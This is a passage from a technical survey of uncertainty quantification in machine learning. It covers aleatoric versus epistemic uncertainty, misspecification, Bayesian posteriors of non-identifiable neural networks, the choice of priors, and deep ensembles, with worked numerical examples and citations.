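If the learner allows for noise, there is no such warning. With unlimited data spread evenly between 0 and 1, the line with the lowest squared error is $x-\tfrac16$. Approximation uncertainty is then zero, because this line is the unique best fit. Its mean squared error on the interval is $\tfrac1{180}$, so a model that estimates noise from its own errors will be too cautious there, reporting noise with a standard deviation of about 0.075 although there is none. At $x=2$, where there are no data, the forecast is far too confident,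 because the line predicts 1.83 and is off by 2.17, or 29 of the reported standard deviations.

*JUCAL* describes how a typical ensemble counts misfit as aleatoric uncertainty when its models are too restricted. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) classifies this misfit as epistemic, even though infinite data and perfectly stable training would not remove it.

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) measured the effect of network size on a simulated two-class problem with known class probabilities. The networks had two hidden layers of 1 to 64 units each. When trained on 20,000 examples, those with one or two units per layer were more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted. More data would not have reduced the excess, so it looked like noise, but wider networks removed it.

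With only 200 examples, widening the networks helped up to a point, then made them worse. The widest ones nearly memorised the data and became overconfident. In one comparison, networks of width 2 and width 64 were equally far from the true probabilities, but the width-2 network was too uncertain and the width-64 network too confident. Someone comparing only their reported uncertainty would have preferred the wider network.

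### Whether flexible networks escape the problem

In these terms, Hüllermeier and Waegeman claim that model uncertainty essentially disappears for deep networks, while approximation uncertainty tends to be high. Sokol and colleagues repeat the claim. In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021) state the point about approximation uncertainty as a general rule that a larger hypothesis set means higher epistemic uncertainty and a need for more data.

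Gruber and colleagues object that inputs may be missing or badly measured, but the claim has another problem even with perfect inputs. It is about every function that the architecture can represent, while training returns functions only from the effective hypothesis set. If that smaller set contains nothing close to $f^*$, there is still model uncertainty.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, give an example. Waegeman also co-wrote the survey that makes the claim about flexible networks. The outcomes in the example follow the curve

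$$\sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right)$$

plus noise with variance $x^4$. Between $x=0$ and $x=0.4$ the curve completes more than seven oscillations with very little noise, and beyond that it is smooth but noisy. Jiménez and colleagues trained a deep ensemble, several separately trained networks, each of which predicts both the average outcome and the noise. Regularisation kept the networks from recovering the oscillations, and they erred in similar ways. The ensemble reported low epistemic uncertainty there and treated its error as noise.

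Jiménez and colleagues still accept that a flexible architecture contains a good approximation to the truth, so they classify the error as estimation bias. The same error is misspecification relative to the effective hypothesis set. Comparing ensemble members does not reveal it.

The claim that flexible networks have high approximation uncertainty is also hard to support with measurements. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) tested whether estimates of epistemic uncertainty fall with more data and with simpler models, as they should. In fully connected classifiers, the estimates did not fall steadily in either case, and they collapsed as the networks grew. The paper leaves the cause open, and other kinds of network might behave differently.

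One possible cause is averaging. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) shows that if each model is itself an ensemble, the disagreement between models vanishes as the ensembles grow. If the members are independent and their predictions have variance $V$, the average of $M$ members has variance $V/M$. For example, $V=1$ and $M=25$ give a variance of 0.04. A large network may contain many parts that act like such an ensemble.

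A wider network can represent every function that a narrower one of the same depth can, so by the monotonicity proof its version space is at least as large. Lower measured disagreement therefore doesn't mean that the data rule out more functions. The claim about flexible networks holds for the functions that an architecture can represent, but it doesn't extend to the functions that training returns.

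### How randomness turns into ignorance

A change of hypothesis set alters estimates of aleatoric uncertainty, but a change of inputs alters the aleatoric uncertainty itself. Suppose that an unrecorded feature $z$ also affects the outcome. By the law of total variance, which Gruber and colleagues apply to this case,

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{z\mid x}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid x,z)\big]+\operatorname{Var}_{z\mid x}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x,z]\big).$$

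To someone who sees only $x$, both terms are aleatoric. Adding $z$ to the inputs removes the second.

For example, suppose a machine's output is $x+1$ when a switch is on and $x-1$ when it is off, and each happens half the time. If the learner does not observe the switch position, the output for a given $x$ has a variance of 1, which more examples cannot reduce. Adding the position as an input reduces this aleatoric variance to zero, but the learner must then learn a function of two inputs. If the switch was off in every example with a large $x$, the data do not determine the output for a large $x$ with the switch on. This uncertainty is epistemic, and examples with a large $x$ and the switch on would remove it.

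Leaving out a feature can also make the reported noise too low. Suppose half the machines are worn, and the output has the same average on all machines but a variance of 4 on worn ones and 0 on new ones. A model without the machine's age will report a variance of 2 for all of them. That is half the true value for the worn machines, even though age would not improve the prediction of the average.

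Engineers had met the same problem before machine learning adopted the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic". In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possible way to reduce it, through more data or a refined model, and aleatoric otherwise. In a passage quoted by Hüllermeier and Waegeman, they conclude that the terms are unambiguous only within a stated model, and that the same uncertainty may be aleatoric in one model and epistemic in another. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) likewise treats the boundary between the two as a decision about where to stop refining the model.

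However, once the inputs, the outcome and the data distribution are fixed, $\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid x)$ has one value, even if nobody knows it, so the boundary is not arbitrary.

### Criticism and defence of the distinction

Recent critics go further and question whether the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is useful at all. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues that researchers use the two terms for more than two things. According to Alamri and colleagues' summary of the argument, researchers need separate concepts for the uncertainty of a forecast, how much more data would reduce it, the accuracy of the model and the spread of the data. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) adds that popular definitions of the two terms contradict each other.

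Other criticism concerns how the two kinds of uncertainty are measured. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) cites experiments in which aleatoric measures detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic measures did, although unfamiliarity should produce epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic measures also predicted disagreement among human annotators about as well as aleatoric ones. *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) lists studies in which aleatoric measures were better than epistemic ones at detecting unfamiliar inputs. These results are stronger evidence against the estimators than against the concepts, since two quantities can differ even if the available measures cannot separate them.

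*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) uses a mathematical example to argue against the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty. Inputs come from two regions. Every label in region 0 is a fair coin toss, while every label in region 1 equals a hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. All the training data come from region 0, and the task is to predict a label in region 1.

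The training data contain no information about the hidden bit, so the mutual information between the bit and the label stays at one bit regardless of the number of training examples. The aleatoric term is zero because anyone who knew the bit could predict the label perfectly. The uncertainty is therefore entirely epistemic by the standard measure. Under the common definition, none of it is epistemic, because more training data would not remove it, even though a single observation from region 1 would.

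This is the same problem as in the two-thermometer example, where unlimited data from the support did not determine the function elsewhere. Young proposes three categories: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from another source would reduce. As with rare prompts, the line between the last two depends in practice on how much data one can collect.

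Young's proof refutes the definition only if "more data" means more data from the same distribution. Sale, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) defend the distinction on similar grounds, according to Alamri and colleagues. Sale and colleagues hold that which uncertainty counts as reducible depends on what the setup allows to change, such as the amount of data, the features or the hypothesis set. On this view, the critics have found faults in particular formalisations rather than in the distinction.

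Alamri and colleagues agree that the terms are meaningful once the setup is explicit, but they want every claim of reducibility to name the resource that would reduce the uncertainty. They also object to the word "reducible". In their simulations, a network trained on few examples was overconfident, and more data made it more uncertain as its predictions approached the true probabilities, so a fall in reported uncertainty does not prove that the predictions have improved.

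The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept that the classification of uncertainty depends on the setup, and Young's example fits the defenders' account if the setup specifies where new data may come from. The criticism applies more strongly to the common practice of labeling an estimator's output "epistemic" without stating what would reduce that uncertainty.

### Uncertainty about the hypothesis set itself

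Hüllermeier and Waegeman consider treating the hypothesis set itself as uncertain, since it may be wrong, but judge this infeasible in practice. The learner would start with several candidate hypothesis sets and assess which is right, as well as which function within each is best.

For version spaces, the extra level changes nothing. A function belongs to the version space of a combined set $H_1\cup H_2$ exactly when it belongs to the version space of $H_1$ or of $H_2$, so

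$$Y_{H_1\cup H_2}(x)=Y_{H_1}(x)\cup Y_{H_2}(x).$$

Someone who cannot decide between straight lines and all quadratics must therefore report the same set of possible values as someone who has chosen all quadratics. At $x=2$, that set contains every number.

If the hypothesis sets and their members have weights, the extra level can change the predictive uncertainty. Suppose that one hypothesis set leaves only the prediction 2, and another leaves 0 and 4 with equal weight. If the second set has a total weight of $q$, the variance of the predictions is $4q$, which is 0.4 for $q = 0.1$ and 2 for $q = 0.5$. All three functions fit the data perfectly, so the variance depends on the prior weights of the sets and their members.

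The proposal also leads to a regress. The list of hypothesis sets may leave out the truth, which seems to require uncertainty about the list, then about the list of possible lists, and so on. Stopping at any level leaves an assumption untested. Allowing every possible function avoids this, but then the data do not constrain predictions at new inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept that some assumptions are unavoidable because it is hard to draw any useful conclusion from data without them.

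Some assumptions concern the setup of the problem rather than the functions. Repeated tosses reveal a coin's bias only if nobody swaps the coin between tosses, and a new rule might add a third outcome, "invalid", for improper tosses. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* uses the term ontological uncertainty for doubt about whether the variables, categories and model class are adequate. It is hard to see how anyone could quantify this doubt reliably, because the calculation would need its own variables and categories, which might also be inadequate.

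Because of the regress, no measure of uncertainty is free of assumptions, but the extra level can still be useful. Shaker and Hüllermeier describe learners that keep a whole set of prior distributions over functions and report a set of forecasts instead of one average. They call these learners Levi agents, after a decision theorist who defended such reasoning. In the example above, a Levi agent that allows any weight $q$ between 10% and 50% would report a variance between 0.4 and 2. Someone still has to choose those limits on $q$, but the reported range shows how much the variance depends on $q$ within them.

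## Priors and the Bayesian posterior of a non-identifiable network

An ordinary Bayesian, unlike a Levi agent, starts from a single prior and updates it with the data to obtain the posterior. As data accumulate, the choice of prior matters less for quantities the data can eventually determine, but part of the prior always remains in the posterior for quantities they can't.

### What the data leave to the prior

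Suppose that a model has two unknowns, $a$ and $b$, and that the probability of the data $D$ depends only on $a$. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by that probability:

$$p(a,b\mid D)\ \propto\ p(D\mid a)\,p(a)\,p(b\mid a).$$

The data enter only through the factor $p(D\mid a)$, which does not involve $b$. For any fixed value of $a$, the distribution of $b$ is therefore the same after the data as before, and averaging over $a$ gives

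$$p(b\mid D)=\int p(b\mid a)\,p(a\mid D)\,da.$$

The posterior of $b$ is the prior of $b$ given $a$, averaged over the posterior of $a$. Once unlimited data have fixed $a$ at some value $a_0$, the posterior of $b$ is the conditional prior $p(b\mid a_0)$.

In the survey example, 80% of people answered and half of them said yes. Let $a$ be the share of yes among those who answer and $b$ the share among those who don't. If the prior makes $b$ independent of $a$ and uniform between 0 and 1, the answers don't change the distribution of $b$. The share of yes in the whole population then has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 5.8 points, no matter how many people the survey reaches. If the prior instead places $b$ within 10 points of $a$, the answers narrow $b$ to between 40% and 60%, and the population share to between 48% and 52%. The answers are informative about $b$ only because the prior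 links it to $a$, and they can't be used to test that link.

A Bayesian analysis of a non-identifiable model is always possible with a proper prior, meaning one whose total probability is 1, but for some quantities the posterior is identical to the prior. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, described this as "no Bayesian free lunch". Dennis Lindley had remarked in 1971 that non-identifiability "causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach", a sentence that San Martín and González (2010) use to illustrate the controversy. Both statements are true, because Bayes' rule with a proper prior always gives a posterior, but a reader may mistake that posterior for evidence. In an example from *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?* (2014), a probability has a prior that peaks at one half, the data contain no information about it, and the posterior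 still peaks at one half. Someone who saw only the posterior might think that the data favoured that value.

Gustafson (2005), in *On Model Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability and Prior Information*, applies the same averaging step to the posterior mean:

$$\mathbb{E}[b\mid D]=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}(b\mid a)\,\big|\,D\,\big].$$

The inner average is a function of $a$ alone, so the usual large-sample theory applies to it. As data accumulate, the estimate of $b$ converges to $\mathbb{E}(b\mid a_0)$ rather than to the true $b$.

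The prior can also keep a strong influence when the model is only just identifiable. Gustafson considers two imperfect tests for a disease, with unknown error rates and unknown prevalence. There are five unknowns, but the four possible combinations of results determine only three numbers. Testing two groups with different prevalences makes the model identifiable in theory, if the tests err independently and have the same error rates in both groups, because there are then six numbers for six unknowns. In one example with 2,000 people and an overall prevalence of 30%, the typical error in the estimated prevalence was still about 12 percentage points when the groups' prevalences differed by 10 points, and about half that when they differed by 20.

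Non-identifiability also makes posteriors harder to compute. Standard sampling algorithms can perform poorly on non-identifiable models. In *Issues of parameterization and computation for posterior inference in partially identified models*, Lee and Gustafson (2024) recommend rewriting the model to separate the identified quantities from the rest.

### The quadratic with a prior

Suppose the three coefficients of $w_0+w_1x+w_2x^2$ have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance $t^2$. Before any data are observed, the prediction at $x=2$, which is $w_0+2w_1+4w_2$, has mean 0 and variance $(1+4+16)t^2=21t^2$.

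The noise-free points $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ fix $w_0=0$ and $w_1+w_2=1$. These two quantities play the role of $a$, and $w_2$ plays the role of $b$. Along the line $w_1=1-w_2$, the prior density is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(1-w_2)^2+w_2^2}{2t^2}\right)\ \propto\ \exp\!\left(-\frac{(w_2-\tfrac12)^2}{t^2}\right),$$

which is a normal distribution with mean $\tfrac12$ and variance $t^2/2$. The prediction $2+2w_2$ therefore has mean 3 and variance $2t^2$. The mean is the same as the prediction that gradient descent from zero gave, because the most probable coefficients under this prior are the smallest ones that fit.

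The measurements at 0 and 1 have removed 19 of the 21 units of variance at $x=2$, and repeating them will never remove the other two. If the measurements are noisy, repeating them lowers the variance towards $2t^2$ but not below it. A measurement anywhere else can lower it further. With $t=1$, one measurement at $x=\tfrac12$ with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 lowers the variance at $x=2$ from 2 to 0.48.

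The standard deviation of the prediction is about $1.4t$, so with the same two data points it is 0.14 for $t=0.1$ and 14 for $t=10$. A narrow posterior therefore does not mean that the data were informative. *Identifiability and Falsifiability* (2023) argues, using mutual information, that adding prior information about a parameter can concentrate its posterior while reducing the amount that the data contribute.

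We can also estimate $t$ from the data. The two points are most probable if $t=\tfrac12$, which gives a standard deviation of 0.71. This works only because all three coefficients share one $t$, so the size of $w_1+w_2$ is informative about the size of $w_2$. Sharing one $t$ is another form of the link that the survey assumes.

### Weights that stay uncertain when the function is known

In the quadratic, the leftover freedom changes the function. In a network, some of it changes only the weights. Rügamer worked out what happens to that part for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and no biases,

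$$f_w(x)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}v_m\operatorname{relu}(u_m\cdot x),$$

with a normal prior on the weights, which has the same effect as a penalty on their squares. The data are unlimited and determine the function.

If a network has exactly as many neurons as the function needs, the uniqueness theorems determine its weights up to rescaling and reordering of the neurons. The penalty is smallest at one scale for each neuron, where the outgoing weight is as large as the norm of the incoming weights. Rügamer concludes that the posterior collapses onto one setting and its reorderings, of which there are 120 for five neurons. This is correct for the settings that minimise the penalised loss, but a posterior under a fixed prior should keep some spread over scales, because rescaling does not change the function and so no amount of data can determine the scale. For example, if the data fix the product of the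 weights in $f_w(x)=w_2w_1x$ at 4 and the prior standard deviation is 3, the posterior density at $(1,4)$ is 61% of that at $(2,2)$, however much data there are.

Spare neurons are another source of non-identifiability, because several neurons can together compute the same function as one. Suppose the true function is $4\operatorname{relu}(x)$, which a single neuron computes with both weights equal to 2. Two neurons can compute it with weights $(1,1)$ and $(\sqrt3,\sqrt3)$, since the first contributes $\operatorname{relu}(x)$ and the second $3\operatorname{relu}(x)$. The sum of squared weights is 8 in both cases, so the penalty is the same.

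In general, each copy $m$ of a true neuron has that neuron's weights multiplied by $\sqrt{c_m}$, and the splitting coefficients $c_m$ are non-negative and add up to 1. In the example they are $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac34$. Rügamer derives their posterior distribution, which is a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for shares of a whole. For $k$ copies of a neuron with $p$ inputs, its density is proportional to

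$$\prod_{m=1}^{k}c_m^{\,\alpha-1},\qquad \alpha=\frac{p+1}{2},$$

so each share has mean $1/k$ and variance

$$\frac{k-1}{k^2(k\alpha+1)}.$$

With five inputs and two copies, a share has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.19. With eight copies, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.07. The formula does not depend on the amount of data. Because the exact splits have zero volume in parameter space, Rügamer considers all settings within a small distance of an exact split and obtains the distribution as the limit when that distance shrinks to zero. The result depends on this construction and on the normal prior.

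To test the theory, Rügamer generated data from a network with five inputs and five hidden neurons, then drew posterior samples for networks with 5, 10, 20 and 40 hidden neurons, using 64 to 16,384 examples. In the five-neuron network, predictions converged to the true function as data accumulated, while the total variance of the weights stayed constant. Almost all of that variance came from reordering the neurons, since it vanished among samples that kept them in one order. In the wider networks, the measured shares closely followed the Dirichlet formula for groups of 2 to 14 copies.

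The sampler hardly ever reordered the neurons. Each run started from a trained network and would be expected to change their order less than once. This does not harm predictions.

### Whether weight variance is epistemic uncertainty

Rügamer's argument for calling the leftover variance epistemic relies on procedures that use the weights directly, for which weight variance is worth measuring. One such procedure learns two tasks in succession and protects the weights that seem important for the first. Redundant neurons inflated the estimated importance about sevenfold, and correcting for this lowered the error on the second task by about 0.125. Another is the standard check of whether several sampling runs have converged, which can indicate failure when the runs have reached the same function with different weights.

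Weight variance has serious defects as a measure of ignorance about the world. It depends on arbitrary units. If an input changes from metres to centimetres, keeping the same predictions requires dividing its weight by 100, which divides the variance of that weight by 10,000. One of Rügamer's measures therefore combines quantities in different units when it adds weight variance to predictive variance. Weight variance also grows with the size of the network. In Rügamer's example of a deep linear model with $d$ weights and prior variance $\tau^2$, its value is $d\tau^2$, so adding redundant parameters could increase it even when the function is fully known.

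Ignorance also has to be about some fact. Rügamer's simulated data came from a network, so true weights existed up to symmetry. Photographs and medical records do not come from a network with the modeller's architecture. The function may be right or wrong about them, but no one could discover a fact that makes $(2,2)$ or $(1,4)$ the correct choice, so "weight uncertainty" would be a less misleading name than "ignorance".

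### When the network grows with the data

Predictive variance vanishes in Rügamer's analysis because the network's size stays fixed as the amount of data increases. Fisher and Marzouk examined networks that grow with the data, where the variance can persist.

The posterior can be computed exactly if the inner weights are restricted to a finite list of candidates. For each candidate, finding the output weights is a linear regression, and the forecast is a normal distribution with a known formula. The full forecast is a mixture of these distributions, in which each candidate counts in proportion to the probability of the training outcomes under it, averaged over the possible output weights.

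In one experiment, Fisher and Marzouk drew 200,000 candidates at random. For some of the networks with 10 inputs, up to 98% of the candidates kept a weight above one in a million. Equal weights would be five in a million, so the data had reduced the weight of nearly every candidate by less than a factor of five. These problems had only 5 to 20 examples. With 100 or 1,000 inputs and about as many examples as hidden neurons, a single candidate often dominated. The variance of the forecast also tended to fall as the networks and data sets grew, but they suspect that this may be an artefact, because 200,000 random draws cover less of the parameter space as it grows.

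They therefore turned to the 1,000 constructed candidates described earlier, which all fit the training data equally well. When they increased the numbers of examples, inputs and hidden neurons in proportion, the predictive variance rose.

This second experiment shows that uncertainty can persist, but not that it typically does. The candidates were designed to fit equally well, so no training set could have favoured one of them, and the experiment tested only how much their predictions would differ. The individual weights looked much like draws from an ordinary normal prior, with a slightly wider spread, but such a prior might assign very little total probability to weight settings with this special structure.

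A linear model shows why the two papers do not conflict. Let it have $D$ inputs, and let each weight have an independent normal prior with variance $1/D$. Each of $n$ noise-free examples with random inputs fixes the weights along one more direction, and the other $D-n$ directions keep their prior. If the inputs have independent standard normal coordinates, the variance of the prediction at a new input averages

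$$1-\frac{n}{D}.$$

The variance is 0.3 both with 70 examples and 100 inputs and with 700 examples and 1,000 inputs. If the number of inputs stays at 100, the variance reaches zero at 100 examples.

Rügamer's largest network has 240 weights and is fitted to up to 16,384 examples. One of Fisher and Marzouk's networks has 100 inputs and 170 hidden neurons and is fitted to 70 examples, so it has 17,170 weights, or 245 per example. Tripling the inputs, neurons and examples raises the ratio to 731, because the number of weights grows with the product of inputs and neurons. Real training runs match neither limit exactly. The image network from the earlier counts has about 24 weights per training image, so it would be optimistic to assume that its data have overwhelmed its prior.

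### Inputs that never varied in training

Even a large data set can leave the prior on a weight unchanged if that weight's input never varies. The handwritten digits in MNIST have black borders, so many pixels are zero in every image. A first-layer weight on such a pixel always multiplies zero and cannot affect the fit. If the weight is independent of the other weights under the prior, its posterior is the same as its prior.

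Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, showed that weights the training data do not constrain can seriously harm Bayesian predictions under covariate shift, where the inputs change between training and use but their relation to the outcome stays the same. They compared Bayesian averaging with the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the single most probable parameter setting, which is roughly what ordinary training with weight decay finds. A normal prior peaks at zero, so the MAP estimate sets the unconstrained weights to zero, whereas posterior samples give them random values.

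Suppose that noise raises 100 border pixels to 0.5 and that each weight has a prior variance of 1. Every neuron in the first layer then receives an extra random term with variance $100\times0.5^2=25$, or a standard deviation of 5. In a model that is linear in its parameters, the positive and negative terms cancel in the average over samples, so the average prediction equals the MAP prediction. A ReLU prevents this cancellation by setting negative inputs to zero, so a neuron whose input would otherwise be zero now has an average output of about 2.

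Izmailov and colleagues sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is slow but accurate. For ResNet-20, the Bayesian average was more than 5 points better than the MAP estimate on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, but on heavily pixelated ones it scored 44% and the MAP estimate 69%. With a small convolutional network on MNIST, one Bayesian version did no better than guessing when the images were brightened or fogged, while an ensemble of ten ordinary networks stayed above 90%. On photographs from a different collection, however, the Bayesian networks beat a single MAP network but not an ensemble.

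Border pixels are the simplest case. The same thing happens along any combination of inputs that is constant in the training data, and in convolutional networks along any combination that is constant in small patches of the images. For the two thermometers that always agree, the data fix $w_1+w_2=2$ but leave $w_1-w_2$ with its prior variance of $2t^2$. If the first thermometer then reads 1 and the second reads 0, the prediction is $w_1$, which has mean 1 and variance $t^2/2$.

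A direct test supports this explanation. Izmailov and colleagues added noise to MNIST images along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. This worsened the Bayesian average's performance but barely affected the MAP estimate's. When the noise was along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust.

The training data contain no information about the border, and the MAP estimate ignores it only because zero is the most probable value of the border weights under the prior. Ignoring the border helps when it contains noise but hurts when it contains something relevant. Ordinary training doesn't always provide this robustness. Izmailov and colleagues note that without weight decay, gradient descent leaves the border weights at their random initial values, just as it never changed $w_1-w_2$ in the quadratic. The Bayesian average is calculated correctly,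 but from a prior that few people would defend, under which an always-black pixel is as likely to matter as any other.

### Trading weights against noise

Some Bayesian networks have a further ambiguity, between the function and the noise. Depeweg and colleagues, whose split of uncertainty appeared in the first section, used networks with an extra random input $z$ for each example:

$$y=f(x,z;W)+\epsilon.$$

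The unobserved $z$ might stand for a patient's stress level on the day of a test. Because it passes through the network, it can produce noise of almost any shape, which makes these models attractive for estimating aleatoric uncertainty. But the posterior covers both the weights $W$ and one noise value for every training example. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2019) showed that variation in the data explained by the weights can instead be explained by the noise values, and vice versa.

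Take a single neuron whose output is $W(x+z)$ when that is positive. For any positive constant $C$, the alternative values

$$\hat W=\frac{W}{C},\qquad \hat z=(C-1)x+Cz$$

give exactly the same output. With $W=2$, $x=3$ and $z=0.4$, the output is 6.8. With $C=0.9$, the alternative is $\hat W\approx2.22$ and $\hat z=0.06$, and the output is again 6.8. The two models differ on a new example, where the noise value is a fresh draw with mean zero. At $x=3$ and $z=0$, the true weight gives 6 and the alternative gives 6.67.

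A prior on $W$ cannot fix this, because the joint posterior density is higher at the wrong weight. Suppose that $z$ has variance 1 and that the mean square of $x$ is 9. The mean square of $\hat z$ is then $0.1^2\times9+0.9^2=0.9$, so the alternative noise values are smaller on average and more probable under their prior. Over 1,000 examples this adds about 50 to the logarithm of the posterior density, while the prior on $W$ contributes a single term that does not grow with the data. Yacoby and colleagues prove that, as data accumulate, the probability that some wrong setting has a higher joint posterior density than the true one approaches 1.

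The theorem concerns the mode of the joint posterior, but a prediction averages over the whole posterior. In the one-neuron example, $W$ can still be recovered from the average outcome at each input. The alternative noise values have a density higher by a factor of $e^{50}$, but their volume is smaller by a factor of $0.9^{1000}$, or about $e^{-105}$, which outweighs the higher density. It is unknown whether averaging prevents biased predictions in general. Yacoby and colleagues write at one point that the theorem implies biased predictions, but they list the question as open among their limitations.

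In practice, exact averaging takes too much computation. The usual approximation treats every weight and noise value as an independent normal variable, and it produced noise estimates that depended on the inputs, contrary to the model's assumptions. Its predictions fitted poorly and misestimated the noise. Yacoby and colleagues instead start from an ordinary trained network with the noise set to zero, and penalise noise estimates that depend on the inputs or depart from their prior. This improved predictions on all five synthetic data sets, and was better than or comparable to the alternatives on five of six real ones.

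On the sixth, which concerns the energy efficiency of buildings, an ordinary Bayesian network had the best average score, but its 95% intervals contained only about 80% of the outcomes, compared with about 94% for the new method. Unlike the usual approximation, the new method also divided uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts much as an accurate sampler did. Yacoby and colleagues nevertheless regard the method as an extension of their theoretical analysis, not as ready for safety-critical use.

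### Better priors

Symmetries of the weights need not harm a Bayesian network's predictions. Yacoby and colleagues cite a theorem by Lee (2000) that, under mild assumptions, the forecasts of ordinary Bayesian networks concentrate on the true function as data accumulate, even though their neurons can be reordered. Rügamer's results agree, so predictive uncertainty cannot be inferred from weight variance alone. However, predictions can remain uncertain where the data do not determine the function itself. For example, in $\operatorname{relu}(x)+c\operatorname{relu}(x-1)$, even unlimited data with $x$ between 0 and 1 leave the posterior of $c$ equal to its prior.

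Another reply is to place the prior on functions instead of weights, and Rügamer agrees that working in function space largely removes the problem of redundant weights. A prior on functions also removes an arbitrary dependence on how the model is written. Writing the quadratic as $w_0+w_1x+3ux^2$, with prior variance $t^2$ on all three parameters, changes the prediction at $x=2$ from a mean of 3 and variance of $2t^2$ to a mean of 3.8 and variance of $3.6t^2$. A prior on the curves gives the same answer for both forms, but someone still has to choose that prior. A person who expects nearly straight lines might give $w_1$ a standard deviation of 1 and $w_2$ one of 0.1. The same two points then lead to a prediction of 2.02 with a standard deviation of 0.2.

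Izmailov and colleagues tried to match the prior to the inputs. Their proposal gives the first-layer weights the covariance

$$\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Along any direction in which the inputs never vary, the prior variance is only $\epsilon$, so those weights stay close to zero. The calculation uses the inputs but not the labels. Accuracy under shift improved considerably, and in most tests the Bayesian average became competitive with an ensemble. It still lost to the MAP estimate on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast. For a convolutional network on MNIST the new prior did little by itself, and they had to design another one.

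This prior makes the forecasts more robust but not better informed. In the two-thermometer example, it forces $w_1$ and $w_2$ to be almost equal. When one thermometer reads 1 and the other 0, the model predicts 1 with near certainty, since the variance is only about $\epsilon/2$. But if the outcome depends on only one thermometer, the right answer is 2 or 0. The standard prior gave the same average prediction with a variance of $t^2/2$, which reflected this uncertainty. A prior that treats unseen variation as irrelevant suits noise and corrupted images, but it would be a poor choice for someone who wants a warning when an input is unlike the training data.

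No amount of data will settle the choice of prior, but a modeller can report how much the predictions depend on it. *Estimation Under Ambiguity* develops this approach for partially identified economic models, selecting the estimate with the smallest worst-case expected loss over all priors in a neighbourhood of a benchmark. A crude version for the quadratic is to vary the prior and report the range of predictions. If $t$ can be anything from 0.1 to 1, and the modeller has no reason to prefer $w_2x^2$ to $3ux^2$, the prediction at $x=2$ has a mean of 3 or 3.8 and a standard deviation anywhere from 0.14 to 1.9.

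## What common uncertainty estimates measure

Exact posteriors take too much computation for most deep networks, so practitioners estimate uncertainty with methods that need less. Each method varies one part of the process and holds the rest fixed, so it can detect disagreement only among the functions it compares.

| Estimate | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Random seed | Data, architecture and training recipe |
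| Dropout | Which units are off | The trained weights |
| Variational and Laplace approximations | Weights near one solution | The choice of solution |
| Last-layer methods | Output weights | The features that earlier layers compute |
| Repeated sampling of answers | The random draw of each word | The whole network |
| Conformal prediction | Nothing (it uses errors on held-out examples) | The whole network |

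### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed a simple alternative to Bayesian networks. Start with a network whose output is a whole forecast: a probability for each class, or a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for a numerical outcome. Train $M$ such networks, five by default, on the full training set, each with its own initial weights and data order. Then average the forecasts. For a numerical outcome the combined variance is

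$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2(x)+\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\mu_m(x)-\bar\mu(x)\big)^2,$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. This is the variance decomposition from the first section with equal weight on every member.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried training each network on its own random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Results got worse, so they used the full training set for every network. In their tests, the ensembles did as well as dropout or better, and gave less certain predictions for unfamiliar inputs.

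Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of uncertainty estimates under distribution shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images in 16 ways at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration worsened as the distortion got stronger. Ensembles of ten networks held up best, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than ordinary ones under medium or strong shift. But most methods tested on digit classifiers still gave highly confident predictions on inputs from a completely different data set.

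Later studies gave less support to using disagreement between ensemble members as a signal of uncertainty. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, found that single larger networks of similar accuracy could match ensembles' uncertainty estimates and robustness. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that on some ImageNet-scale tests, detecting unfamiliar images by disagreement gave a false-positive rate 30 to 40% worse than using the entropy of one network's forecast. They suggest that ensembles detect unfamiliar inputs well because averaging improves any classifier, including one that separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

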